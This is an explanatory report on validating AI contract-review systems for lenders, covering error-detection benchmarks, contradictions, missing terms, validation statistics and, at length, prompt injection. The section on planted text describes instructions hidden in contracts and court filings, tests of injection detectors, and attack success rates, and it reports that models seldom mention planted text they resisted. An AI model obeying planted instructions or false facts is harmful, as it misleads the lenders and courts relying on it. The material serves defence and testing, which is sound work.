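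CLAUSE shows why a lender should never buy a tool on its recall alone, but its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Planted errors may also read less naturally than real ones, such as an 8 in place of a 6. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of research papers, people judged that 34% of 50 model-written contradictions did not flow naturally in the surrounding text.

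*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents FinED-Bench, a benchmark closer to ordinary financial work. It contains 973 mostly Chinese documents, including insurance contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 planted errors. The researchers scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is low whenever either measure is low, so a model that flags everything scores poorly. Of the models tested on the full set, GPT-4o had the highest F1, 48.3 out of 100, with 37.8% precision and 67.1% recall.

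The human score of 63.6 comes from two second-year finance students who each checked a sample of 100 documents. The table gives results for the benchmark's three levels of error.

| Type of error | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Students' precision | Students' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
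| Financial reasoning, such as clauses that conflict | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students at every level, but its F1 score was lower because most of its flags were wrong, unlike the students'. A lender more worried about missed terms than false alarms might prefer the model's results. Experienced loan lawyers might well do better than both the model and the students.

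In the result most relevant to the $80 million example, GPT-4o found 60% of the errors where figures disagreed in different parts of a document, but only about 9% of its flags for these errors were correct. The scoring was strict, since a flag that identified the right sentence but gave the wrong type of error counted as wrong. Even so, adding up the schedule with code is clearly the better check.

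According to He and colleagues, F1 scores also fell from 40.2 to 16.7 as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,200 words. The longer documents were often of different types, so length may not explain the whole drop. The best score on bond prospectuses, which were among the longest documents, was 9.5. Most models also scored lowest on errors in the middle of a document, where the covenants in a loan agreement often appear.

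The researchers tested GPT-5 only on a small English set. Its F1 of 53.4 was the best result on that set, but its precision was only 57% and its recall 50%.

### Contradictions between distant sections

Newer models can find many contradictions if they read the whole document. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence agreement. For example, one section of the licence agreement capped a party's liability and another removed the cap for data breaches, though neither section was wrong by itself.

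Fukui tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Nine of the ten missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when a single copy of the model read the whole document. When Fukui divided each document among five copies of the same model and combined their reviews into one report, those nine models missed 74% to 100%.

The copies originally had section labels that didn't match the documents, which could have caused some of the failures. Fukui corrected the labels and repeated the test with Opus 4.7 on two of the documents. The share of contradictions the model found still fell from 87.5% to 15%.

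Many commercial tools split long files without telling the user. In the example loan, one copy of the model might read the clause with the $80 million limit while another reads the schedule at the back. A buyer should ask the vendor whether any one copy reads the whole agreement, and test the tool on a contract whose first and last pages contradict each other. If the file is too long for one reading, the system can extract the figures from every part and compare them with code.

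Fukui reports false alarms only for the divided reviews, so his results don't show how many a single reader would raise. With only 16 contradictions, the exact rates would probably differ on another set of documents, but the gap between whole and divided reading is much too large to be explained by that variation.

A flag should also identify the conflicting passages. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, who work at American Express, point out that even a perfect yes-or-no detector is of little help if the user can't find the problem. They use three measures for the passages a system cites, the first of which comes from earlier research:

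- An evidence hit means that the system cited every conflicting passage.
- Evidence recall is the share of the conflicting passages that it cited.
- Evidence precision is the share of its cited passages that really conflict.

A system that flags the altered example loan but cites only the clause has 100% evidence precision and 50% evidence recall, but scores no hit. Citing the whole agreement would score a hit and 100% recall, but precision would be close to zero and the reviewer would have to read everything. A system that detects 80% of contradictions and cites all the conflicting passages in 70% of those cases gives a complete result for 56% of contradictions.

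Tan and colleagues also tested a way to find more of the passages. They removed the sentences the model had cited, asked it again, and repeated this until it found nothing more. A final call to the model then removed weak candidates. The method improved the citations of GPT-4o and a smaller model on documents of about 38 sentences. It might work less well on a loan agreement, because removing the clause with the $80 million limit also removes the evidence that the schedule is wrong.

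### Unusual terms

A model trained on many contracts can predict what a clause usually contains, and may rely on that prediction when a contract departs from it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this ability by hiding a clause in a real contract, describing a dispute that depended on it, and asking models to choose among four possible outcomes. Across three contracts, six models from 2026 were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers.

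Arbel and Hoffman then rewrote the contracts to favour the other party, and the models' accuracy fell to 60%. It was 68% when the models received only the contract's title. The models clearly used the text they received, but Arbel and Hoffman describe them as "excessively obstinate" when the contract had been reversed.

A larger test with 119 recent contracts gave a similar result. The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 60% when it reversed it. This split is approximate because a model helped sort the clauses into those groups. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which had a clause that reversed a usual rule, so asking a second model would not have helped with those.

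Accuracy on credit facilities was 95%, but standard loan terms are so predictable that a model can often answer correctly without the clause. A lender that tests its system only on standard agreements could therefore overestimate how reliably the system reads contracts. The test set should include unusual terms, such as a covenant that applies only to drawings above $5 million.

In contract review the model can normally see the clause, so the error rate on unusual terms should be much lower than 40%. The study is better evidence that a model may supply the market's usual term, as if the parties had agreed to it, when a clause is missing or the system fails to retrieve it.

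Finding a clause and recognizing that it is bad for the client are separate skills. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test in which models reviewed clauses that the other party had proposed in Japanese contracts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points on checklists based on official commentary, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. Opus wrote the checklists and graded the answers, so its own score may be too high. The checklists included negotiating advice as well as risks, so the score doesn't show what share of the serious problems Opus missed. Still, it is a poor basis for letting the model decide alone whether a changed clause matters.

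### Missing terms

Terms can also be missing without any sign of a deletion. Suppose someone removes "including after each new drawing" from the example loan's covenant. The sentence still reads well and the figures still agree, but the borrower may now be able to take the full $8 million in July. File comparison would find the deletion if the lender had the approved text. Otherwise, the system needs some other information about which terms the covenant should contain.

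A model also has to interpret missing terms correctly. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) had language models judge how ten simplified life insurance contracts would apply in 58 situations. The models were less reliable when the answer depended on a contract's exact scope. A mistake about the scope of a loan agreement could cost the lender money. If the agreement has no clause restricting new debt, the borrower is generally free to take on more, but a model that treats the missing clause as a ban would report a protection the lender doesn't have.

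*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests a remedy from medicine, which is to check a document against a list, one fact at a time. A model that judged whole clinical notes approved versions with an important fact missing, but checking the notes against a list revealed the omission.

A lender can do the same with a list of terms it expects in every loan. For each term, the system should return a quotation or "not found", and code should reject any answer that has neither. A person should review each "not found" result, because the term may be in a document the system never received.

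The items need to be specific. The altered example loan would pass "Is there a limit on total debt?", but asking "Does the debt limit apply after each new drawing?" would reveal the missing words. Such a list can include only terms that someone expected, so someone should add any unusual protection the lender negotiates to the list for that loan.

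## Text planted to mislead the model

A counterparty can also leave the agreed terms unchanged and add text meant for the model that reads them. Suppose the borrower's lawyers draft the July amendment to the example loan. The $60 million limit is correct and the debt covenant is unchanged, but an extra sentence instructs any AI reviewer to report that new drawings need no covenant test. If the lender's system follows that instruction, the lender may pay out the $8 million even though the contract lets it refuse. Unlike an altered figure, such a sentence usually doesn't change what the parties owe each other.

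Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's question and the document together as text. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* explains that models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from the contents of a document. This matters in contract review because the other party often writes the document and may gain if the review goes wrong.

Contracts also contain many legitimate commands. A loan agreement requires the borrower to deliver its accounts and the agent to notify the lenders, and some of its clauses override others. Software that tries to detect planted text by looking for commands will find hundreds of them in a loan agreement that nobody has tampered with.

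Planted text falls into four classes, which can overlap:

- Orders to the reader tell the model what to answer, what to leave out or which passage to rely on.
- False claims of authority imitate the lender's own software or an earlier stage of its review.
- Claims that a point is already settled state, for example, that lawyers have approved a term or that another document covers it. They give no order.
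- Text invisible to people is in the file, where software can extract it, but a person looking at the page doesn't see it.

Claims that a point is settled are the hardest to handle, because they may be true. Lenders sometimes waive covenants and sign side letters. If the example amendment stated that a side letter had replaced the debt covenant, the lender should ask for the side letter before deciding whether anyone meant to deceive.

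### Eleven injection detectors on real contracts

Many injection detectors are small models that score a passage from 0 to 1. Their makers designed them mainly for chat, where a sudden command is suspicious. In November 2026, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested eleven of them on 683 private commercial contracts and the 510 public contracts in CUAD, in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. The researchers work for Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software.

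Most of the detectors split a contract into pieces of about 512 tokens and flagged the whole document if any piece scored high. Longer contracts are therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 12% of contracts with 13 pieces (the median in the study) and 78% of loan agreements with 150 pieces.

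To measure detection, the researchers took 60 contracts from each collection and added one passage at a time. Nine passages contained orders or false claims of authority, meant to change the answer to a question about service levels (promises of measurable performance). Three stated that the question was already settled. Two were harmless: an ordinary clause about notices, and a request that AI reviewers include the agreement's date in their summaries.

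The paired score compares each altered contract with its own original and is roughly the chance that the altered copy scores higher. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without this pairing, a tester could mistake a peculiarity of the contract for a successful detection. For the detector ProtectAI v2, differences between contracts accounted for 97.6% of the variation in scores on the private collection.

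A detector can get a high paired score just by reacting to any new text, so the table also gives the score on harmless additions, which should be close to 0.5. All figures are for the private contracts.

| Detector | Clean contracts flagged | Paired score, orders and false authority | Paired score, harmless additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 0.828 | 0.717 |
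| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.0% | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.0% | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt | 1.7% | 0.982 | 0.696 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with a prompt | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.642 |

DistilBERT and deepset both flagged all 510 public contracts, so a bank using either one would have to send almost every contract to a person. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but only because it flagged almost nothing.

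Horizon Labs trained its detector specifically on text planted in documents, and it has the best score of the eleven detectors. It also scores 0.833 on harmless additions, so a large part of its apparent skill is noticing new text in a contract. That is little use in a negotiation, where every draft has some.

The researchers also wrote a list of five search patterns for well-known attack phrases. The list flagged 0.3% of the clean private contracts and none of the clean public ones, and it caught 22% of the attacks. None of the eleven detectors beat it on both false alarms and recall.

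### Why the detectors failed

Heimann's team then scored 504 sentences that varied in purpose and wording. Most detectors responded far more to the wording than to what the sentence asked the reader to do. Adding one stock attack phrase raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.04 to about 0.94. Wolf Defender, the best of the eleven detectors at distinguishing sentences by purpose, flagged harmful instructions 27.9 percentage points more often than a harmless one, compared with 97.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

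Surrounding text also made attacks harder to detect. The detector ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when tested on their own, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

A buyer also cannot rely on a ranking of detectors from another organization's test. When the question changed from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired score rose from 0.369 to 0.765 and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. A lender would have to test detectors on its own loan agreements, with attacks aimed at the fields it extracts.

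### General models as detectors

The two Claude models in the table are general language models. Heimann and colleagues prompted each to identify whom an instruction addresses and what effect it would have. Opus perfectly separated the altered contracts from their originals when the planted text used orders or false authority. It flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts.

Haiku is much cheaper than Opus but flagged the harmless request for the agreement's date about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore had Haiku read everything and Opus recheck only what Haiku had flagged. On the private contracts, this found 90.0% of the attacks with no false alarms and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus alone. Opus could remove Haiku's false alarms but could not catch the attacks Haiku had missed, so one in ten still got through.

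The eleven detectors did little or no better than chance at detecting claims that a point was already settled. The Claude models found some of these claims, and Haiku found more than Opus. Opus may therefore reject some of Haiku's correct flags in the combined arrangement.

These results are good evidence against the small detectors. The evidence for the Claude models is somewhat weaker because the same team wrote the main attacks and the prompt for finding them, though it also tried attacks written by a GPT model that had not seen the originals. The private contracts are mostly software and service agreements, and none of the attacks used hidden text. The study measured only detection. A detector might miss a sentence that the reviewing model would have ignored anyway, so a lender also needs to know how often planted text changes an answer.

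### How often planted text changes the answer

Two studies from 2026 measured that effect and appear to disagree. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran roughly 40,000 grading trials at the Wharton School in April. They inserted instructions to award full marks into 72 student papers and 72 research papers, then had models grade each paper out of 10. The instructions raised scores by an average of about 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by nearly 20 points for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

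The average obscures one weakness among the stronger models. Some versions of the order moved Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 points on the longer papers, and loan agreements are even longer than those papers.

In November, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) reported a far higher figure in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*: the planted text had its intended effect in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. They had five models turn invented industrial documents into structured records, for example by extracting the terms of a supplier's offer.

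Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. Three of Watson's five were small open models, which the attacks fooled 84% to 90% of the time. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model that the paper calls 4.6 in some places and 5 in others. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers to keep loan data private should therefore worry more about planted text than a bank that uses a current frontier model.

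The type of attack mattered too. Orders to override the instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet, which fits the Wharton results. False facts worked on it 45% of the time and on GPT-4o every time. An order to give full marks contradicts the user's request, whereas a false price looks like the information the model is supposed to extract.

The two headline figures also measure different things. One is the average change in marks, and the other is the share of attacks that succeeded. Watson and colleagues put half of their planted text directly into the prompt, which a borrower normally can't access. When they put the text inside the document, 57.0% of attacks succeeded.

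Extracting loan terms is closer to the industrial task than to grading. False facts are harder to resist in a contract because genuine amendments also say that an earlier figure no longer applies and give a new one. A model that ignored every such statement would resist the attack, but it would also report the example loan's limit as the outdated $50 million.

A lender can't rely on the model to mention planted text that it resisted. In the grading trials, the frontier models mentioned such text only 1.4% of the time.

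### Hidden instructions in court filings

Courts recorded a series of real attempts in 2026. On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on an instruction hidden in a worker's statement of claim, according to a commentary published by the Brazilian bar association OAB-MT. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the instruction was meant to make any AI tool used in the case write a superficial defence and leave the worker's documents unchallenged. On that reading, the employer's lawyers could have been a target, as a lender could be when reviewing a borrower's draft. Mintz, however, describes the target as the court's own AI.

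A court's system flagged planted text before its model could process it. The judge fined a worker's two lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, about $16,000, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*.

The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they were protecting their client from improper use of AI. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that the bar suspended both, then lifted one suspension after a technical check did not confirm that the lawyer had worked on the electronic file. A lender that finds planted text should be slow to assign blame, because a loan draft passes through several firms and often starts from an old template.

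A Connecticut court employee noticed odd blank spaces in the filings of a plaintiff without a lawyer. The spaces contained nearly invisible instructions for AI systems to side with the plaintiff, who called the instructions an "audit" of the court, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The court doesn't use AI to read filings, so the instructions could not have worked. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that on 6 August the judge still punished the attempt by requiring the plaintiff to file on paper.

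Brazil's Supreme Court has fined at least two lawyers for hidden instructions (Veja, *Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA*; Bernardes, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*). Another high court, the Superior Court of Justice, scanned almost 6 million filings for such instructions. Its software flagged 116, and staff had confirmed 40 of those by 11 November (Veja, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*).

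That is about seven confirmed cases per million filings, although the scan may have missed others. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% would have wrongly flagged about 18,000 of the court's filings.

Job applicants seem to plant text far more often. Mintz cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which about 1% had hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained false facts, such as invented skills, and no instructions to the model.

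None of these cases involved a financial contract. Heimann and colleagues report few documented attacks on AI contract review of any kind, so they built their own. The shortage of public cases is only mildly reassuring. Courts publish their sanctions, but a lender that found planted text in a draft would probably complain privately, and one that never checked for it would have nothing to report.

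### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A lender can find hidden text by comparing what the software extracts with what a person can see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads it with character recognition and reports any suspicious words missing from the image. This method doesn't require knowing how the text was hidden.

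PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 research papers, a rate of about 0.09%. It also found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that contained some, mostly CVs and research papers. That detection rate is slightly inflated because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases similar to those the tool looks for.

The tool starts from a list of ten phrases, several of them about hiring or reviewing papers. A hidden sentence stating that the commitment is $80 million would probably not resemble any of them, so the tool would never examine it. For loan agreements, comparing every amount, date and party name with the page image would be better. That would produce more false alarms, because character recognition misreads some figures, but an employee can resolve each one by looking at the page.

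The comparison also has to use the same text that the model receives. Murray found that ChatGPT could read some hidden text in PDFs that a common conversion program skipped. A lender that checks its own converted text but sends the original PDF to the model could miss hidden text that the model reads. Sending the model only the checked text prevents this, but the model then loses the visual layout of the tables.

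This kind of comparison will not find planted text that is visible on the page. A busy lawyer may be almost as likely to miss a visible sentence on page 94 of a loan agreement as an invisible one.

### Screening and what to do with a flag

A detector should handle visible planted text, and on current evidence a prompted general model is a much better choice for this than a small specialized one. Recall could be lower than 90% against a determined counterparty, because they can test their wording on the same public models before sending the draft.

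Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a person instead of blocking the document. Letting software delete the text it flags is also risky in a contract, because that text may be a binding term. If the system removed a real waiver of the debt covenant, it would wrongly report that the covenant still protected the lender.

The lender can instead ask the model its question twice, with and without the flagged sentence. If the answers differ, the sentence affects the result. It may still be genuine, as the July amendment is, so someone who knows the deal has to decide whether it is.

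### Checking the answer

Quotation checks catch some of the attacks that get past screening. If the system obeys the planted sentence and reports that new drawings need no covenant test, it has to quote text to support that answer. Code will reject an invented clause, and if the system quotes the planted sentence, a reviewer will see that it is an instruction to AI systems and not a contract term.

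If the model follows a planted instruction to report a term as missing, its answer will contain no quotation to check. This is another reason for a person to review every "not found" answer.

Quotation checks also fail when the planted text reads like an ordinary term. The lender then needs a source that the borrower did not write, as with the altered $80 million limit. Watson and colleagues similarly recommend, for industrial documents, several sources that a system can check against one another.

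### Limiting what the system can do

Some attacks will get through all of these checks, and the damage they do depends on what the system can access. Mintz advises giving AI tools only the access they need and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action. For example, a system that reads one borrower's draft doesn't need to open other borrowers' files or send email.

Planted text can do harm even when a search aid only displays answers. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that text planted in a document could make the legal assistant Vincent display a fake login page, which would have sent the user's password to the attacker. Mondaq reports that Vincent's maker, vLex, has since fixed the flaw. Showing answers as plain text, with no active links or web content, would reduce this risk.

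A model's warnings can leak information too. In one of Watson's trials, Claude Sonnet correctly flagged a confidential reference as out of place, but repeated it in the warning.

Restricting access does not correct a wrong answer. A lawyer who believes the false report about the covenant may personally approve the $8 million drawing. For payments, the lender can use the covenant formula that its staff have already reviewed instead of relying on a fresh reading of the borrower's documents. The code will then refuse the drawing even if the planted sentence misleads the model. The borrower could still defeat the formula by supplying a false EBITDA figure, so the lender also needs to run ordinary fraud checks on the accounts.

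## Testing the system before and during use

Validation tests whether the whole system is fit for a stated use. Without it, a lender that has built all these checks still doesn't know how often they fail together.

### From a stated use to a decision

The bank starts by writing down what the system may do. For the limit database, it could write: "The system proposes the total commitment and debt covenant for English-language corporate loans, and an employee confirms each entry." Testers can use that sentence to decide which contracts to collect. The sentence also stops anyone from later citing the test results to justify automatic payments.

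Next, the bank defines a serious error, for example as any wrong answer that could lead the lender to pay out money it need not lend or to refuse a drawing it must fund. Reporting the example loan's limit as $80 million is serious, and so is leaving out the words "including after each new drawing". The missing commas in "$60000000" are not serious unless another program has to read the field.

The test set should come from the bank's own files, with amendments, scans and unusual templates in roughly the proportions that staff see. Testers then add pairs of altered contracts and contracts with planted text. Some of the set has to stay hidden from the developers and the vendor, because a team that adjusts its prompts until the system handles the test contracts correctly learns little about how it will handle new ones.

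The bank sets its pass marks before anyone sees a result, because a project team that has seen poor results will be tempted to relax them. Someone who didn't build the system and doesn't benefit from its launch should run the test and report to whoever makes the decision.

That person can approve the system, restrict it or reject it. Suppose the system reads original agreements well but often applies amendments too early. The bank could approve it for loans without amendments and send the rest to staff, provided the document register reliably shows which loans have been amended.

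### Splitting the results

A system can perform well on average and still fail on the cases that matter. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models on completing a database of corporate events, and used a risk score to choose which answers to accept without review. Only 3.7% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's accepted answers were wrong, but that low rate came mostly from cases where the right answer was negative. On positive cases, 44% to 71% of accepted answers were wrong, depending on the model.

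A high overall score can hide frequent errors on one type of loan clause. If 950 of 1,000 test questions concern ordinary terms and 50 concern amended limits, a system that gets half the amended limits wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. The report to the decision-maker should therefore give separate error counts for each type of clause. Within each type, it should count serious and minor errors separately, because ten wrong notice addresses lower an average as much as ten wrong commitments.

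### Shared benchmarks and the bank's own tests

A bank might hope to avoid this work by relying on a published benchmark. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that a benchmark score alone should never be enough to approve a financial system. They want evidence in five areas:

- Data: the quality of the test set and of the documents the system searches.
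- Model design: whether the model, search method and prompts suit the task.
- Performance: whether answers are correct, complete and supported, including on noisy or hostile input.
- Use and governance: who may use the system, when a person takes over and what triggers a retest.
- IT architecture and implementation: speed, security, and what happens when a supplier's service fails.

They mainly argue that benchmarks usually test a model or a task in isolation, while many failures arise between components. One example is the two Claude models that scored zero on credit agreements because an interface rejected the files.

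*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* is a position paper, however. It draws on experience at Prometeia, a consultancy that validates such systems for financial institutions, and reports no measurements. It therefore can't show that banks gathering all five kinds of evidence make fewer mistakes. Prometeia also has a commercial interest in the kind of work the paper recommends.

Shared benchmarks are also useful because outsiders can check the answer key and every vendor faces the same questions. A bank that writes its own test may make it too easy without noticing, and a small bank may not have enough loans to write one. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on a few hundred prompts is strong evidence against fairly common failures. Kaur studied tests for harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to missed contract terms.

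Payzun and colleagues accept benchmarks for comparing models and for initial screening, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. A sensible bank would use public benchmark results to choose two or three models, then decide between them by testing them on its own contracts.

### How many contracts a clean result needs

If a system misses a share *p* of altered contracts, and the contracts are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1% and 299 contracts, that chance is just under 5%. A system that catches all 299 could still have a miss rate above 1%, but a system with such a rate would catch them all less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate.

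To find the number of contracts for any other bound, set the chance equal to 5% and solve for *n*:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Kaur traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table extends the result to tests with one or two misses.

| Misses found | Contracts for a 5% bound | For a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
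|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The bank has to choose its row before testing. If it finds one miss in 299 contracts, it can't test another 174 and claim the 1% bound. It would have stopped at 299 if it had found no misses, so the system would be getting two chances to pass.

Measuring the error rate for each clause type separately requires more contracts. If a test of 300 contracts spread evenly over 15 clause types finds no errors, each type has only 20 contracts, and the upper bound on the error rate for any single type is about 14%. Most banks will have to concentrate their testing on the few clauses where an error is serious, such as the commitment, its effective date and the debt covenant.

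The usual "plus or minus" formula is no help when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the system were perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how many altered contracts a bank receives. A bank that receives ten a year would miss about one a decade. That might be tolerable for typing errors, but a counterparty who knows the system can choose the kind of alteration it misses, and the average miss rate in testing is a poor guide to how often that would succeed.

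### Near-copies of one template

The arithmetic holds only if each contract is an independent test. A tester who makes 30 copies of each of ten amendments, changing the names and amounts, has 300 files but much less evidence than 300 unrelated contracts would provide. If the system can read the first copy of an amendment, it can probably read the other 29.

A standard correction divides the number of files by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of copies per template and *ρ* measures how strongly the copies' results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 copies and a *ρ* of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 files are equivalent to about 19 independent contracts. A clean result gives an upper bound of roughly 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent contracts. If every copy of a template gives the same result, the files are equivalent to ten contracts and the bound is 26%.

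If a test finds no errors, there are none to compare, so the tester can't estimate *ρ* and has to assume a cautious value. Similarly, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that if each category in a test comes from a single source, no analysis of that test can show how much results vary between sources. A bank therefore needs to collect examples of each important clause from several law firms and several years.

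Failures can also depend on one small detail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took several school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For one small model, about 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls involved the fraction 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of those failures, however many questions it included.

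The same pattern can make testing more efficient. By learning which inputs caused failures and sampling those more heavily, Kim's team estimated the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer model runs. A bank could test more amendments with delayed effective dates, where errors in covenant formulas have already occurred. It would have to weight the results by how often such amendments occur to avoid overstating the overall error rate.

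### What "The Verification Tax" proves

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) summarizes a set of theorems as "better models are harder to audit". The theorems concern calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated system is 98% confident in each of 1,000 answers, about 980 are right. Calibration matters to a bank that lets high-confidence answers skip human review.

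Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy more precisely than about (*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here *m* is the number of answers that people have checked, *ε* is the system's error rate, and *L* is a limit on how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes.

With *L* = 1, an error rate of 1% and 300 checked answers, the formula gives about three percentage points, which is three times the error rate. Reducing that to half a point would take about 80,000 checked answers. With fewer than roughly 1/*ε* checked answers, here 100, even a gap as large as the error rate is undetectable.

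These results assume that the gap changes smoothly with confidence and that most of the model's confidence scores lie near its true accuracy. Wang also shows that if the tester can choose which confidence levels to check, the precision improves to about √(*ε*/*m*), so measuring the gap to within half a percentage point takes around 400 answers. A bank should therefore check many answers close to the confidence level above which answers skip review.

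Accuracy is much easier to measure than calibration. Wang calculates that on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, the smallest measurable difference in calibration is 4.7 times the smallest measurable difference in accuracy. The theorems don't change the number of contracts needed for a 1% bound on misses, which is still 299.

Wang also proves that the number of contracts needed to check calibration can, again in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of steps in a system. For ten steps, it grows by a factor of 1,024 when *L* is 2. A bank that checks only whether the final answer is right needs the same number of contracts however many steps there are, but it will learn less about which step failed.

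Wang also proves that a judge without access to correct answers can't guarantee a good estimate of a system's calibration. The proof assumes that the evidence available to the judge would be the same whether or not the system was well calibrated. A model that can read the loan agreement can often work out the right answer itself, so it may still be useful as a judge, but without a guarantee.

### When another model grades the answers

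Code can grade amounts and dates, but explanations are harder to grade, so testers often use another language model to judge them. Payzun and colleagues list 19 problems with this practice. Judges may give higher scores to long answers, confident references, or models from their own family, and several judges can miss the same errors. Payzun's team recommends writing down the scoring rules, using a fixed version of the judge, and regularly comparing its scores with those of experts.

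Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked language models acting as judges to pick the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed its verdict 14.7% of the time. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an uneven mix of "accept" and "reject" examples in a judge's prompt could raise the reported accuracy but never lowered it.

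Adding more language models as judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles checking whether a quotation supports an answer. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine gave about as much information as two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, on questions where people often disagree, so the models might do better on a clear loan term.

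A bank can correct a judge's score if people grade a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the system is really right 95% of the time, this judge will accept only 87% of its answers. The correction recovers the true figure:

- (0.87 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.95

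The same judge would report 60% accuracy for a system that is right half the time, so its estimates can be too high or too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out for one model may not hold for another. The bank therefore needs people to grade a new sample after it changes models.

### The Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score

Ahuja's score covers five banking tasks: extracting debt terms, finding precedent clauses, writing company profiles, choosing comparable takeovers, and extracting the terms of share and convertible offerings. Language models judge every output, marking it from 0 to 5 on each of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, numerical consistency, traceable evidence and usefulness for a decision.

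The debt task is the closest to a loan check. It uses 15 real bond prospectuses (although Ahuja names 19 issuers) and three invented term sheets in a Nordic style.

| Model | Debt terms, main judge | All five tasks, average of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.95 | 4.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.62 | 4.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.11 | 3.15 |

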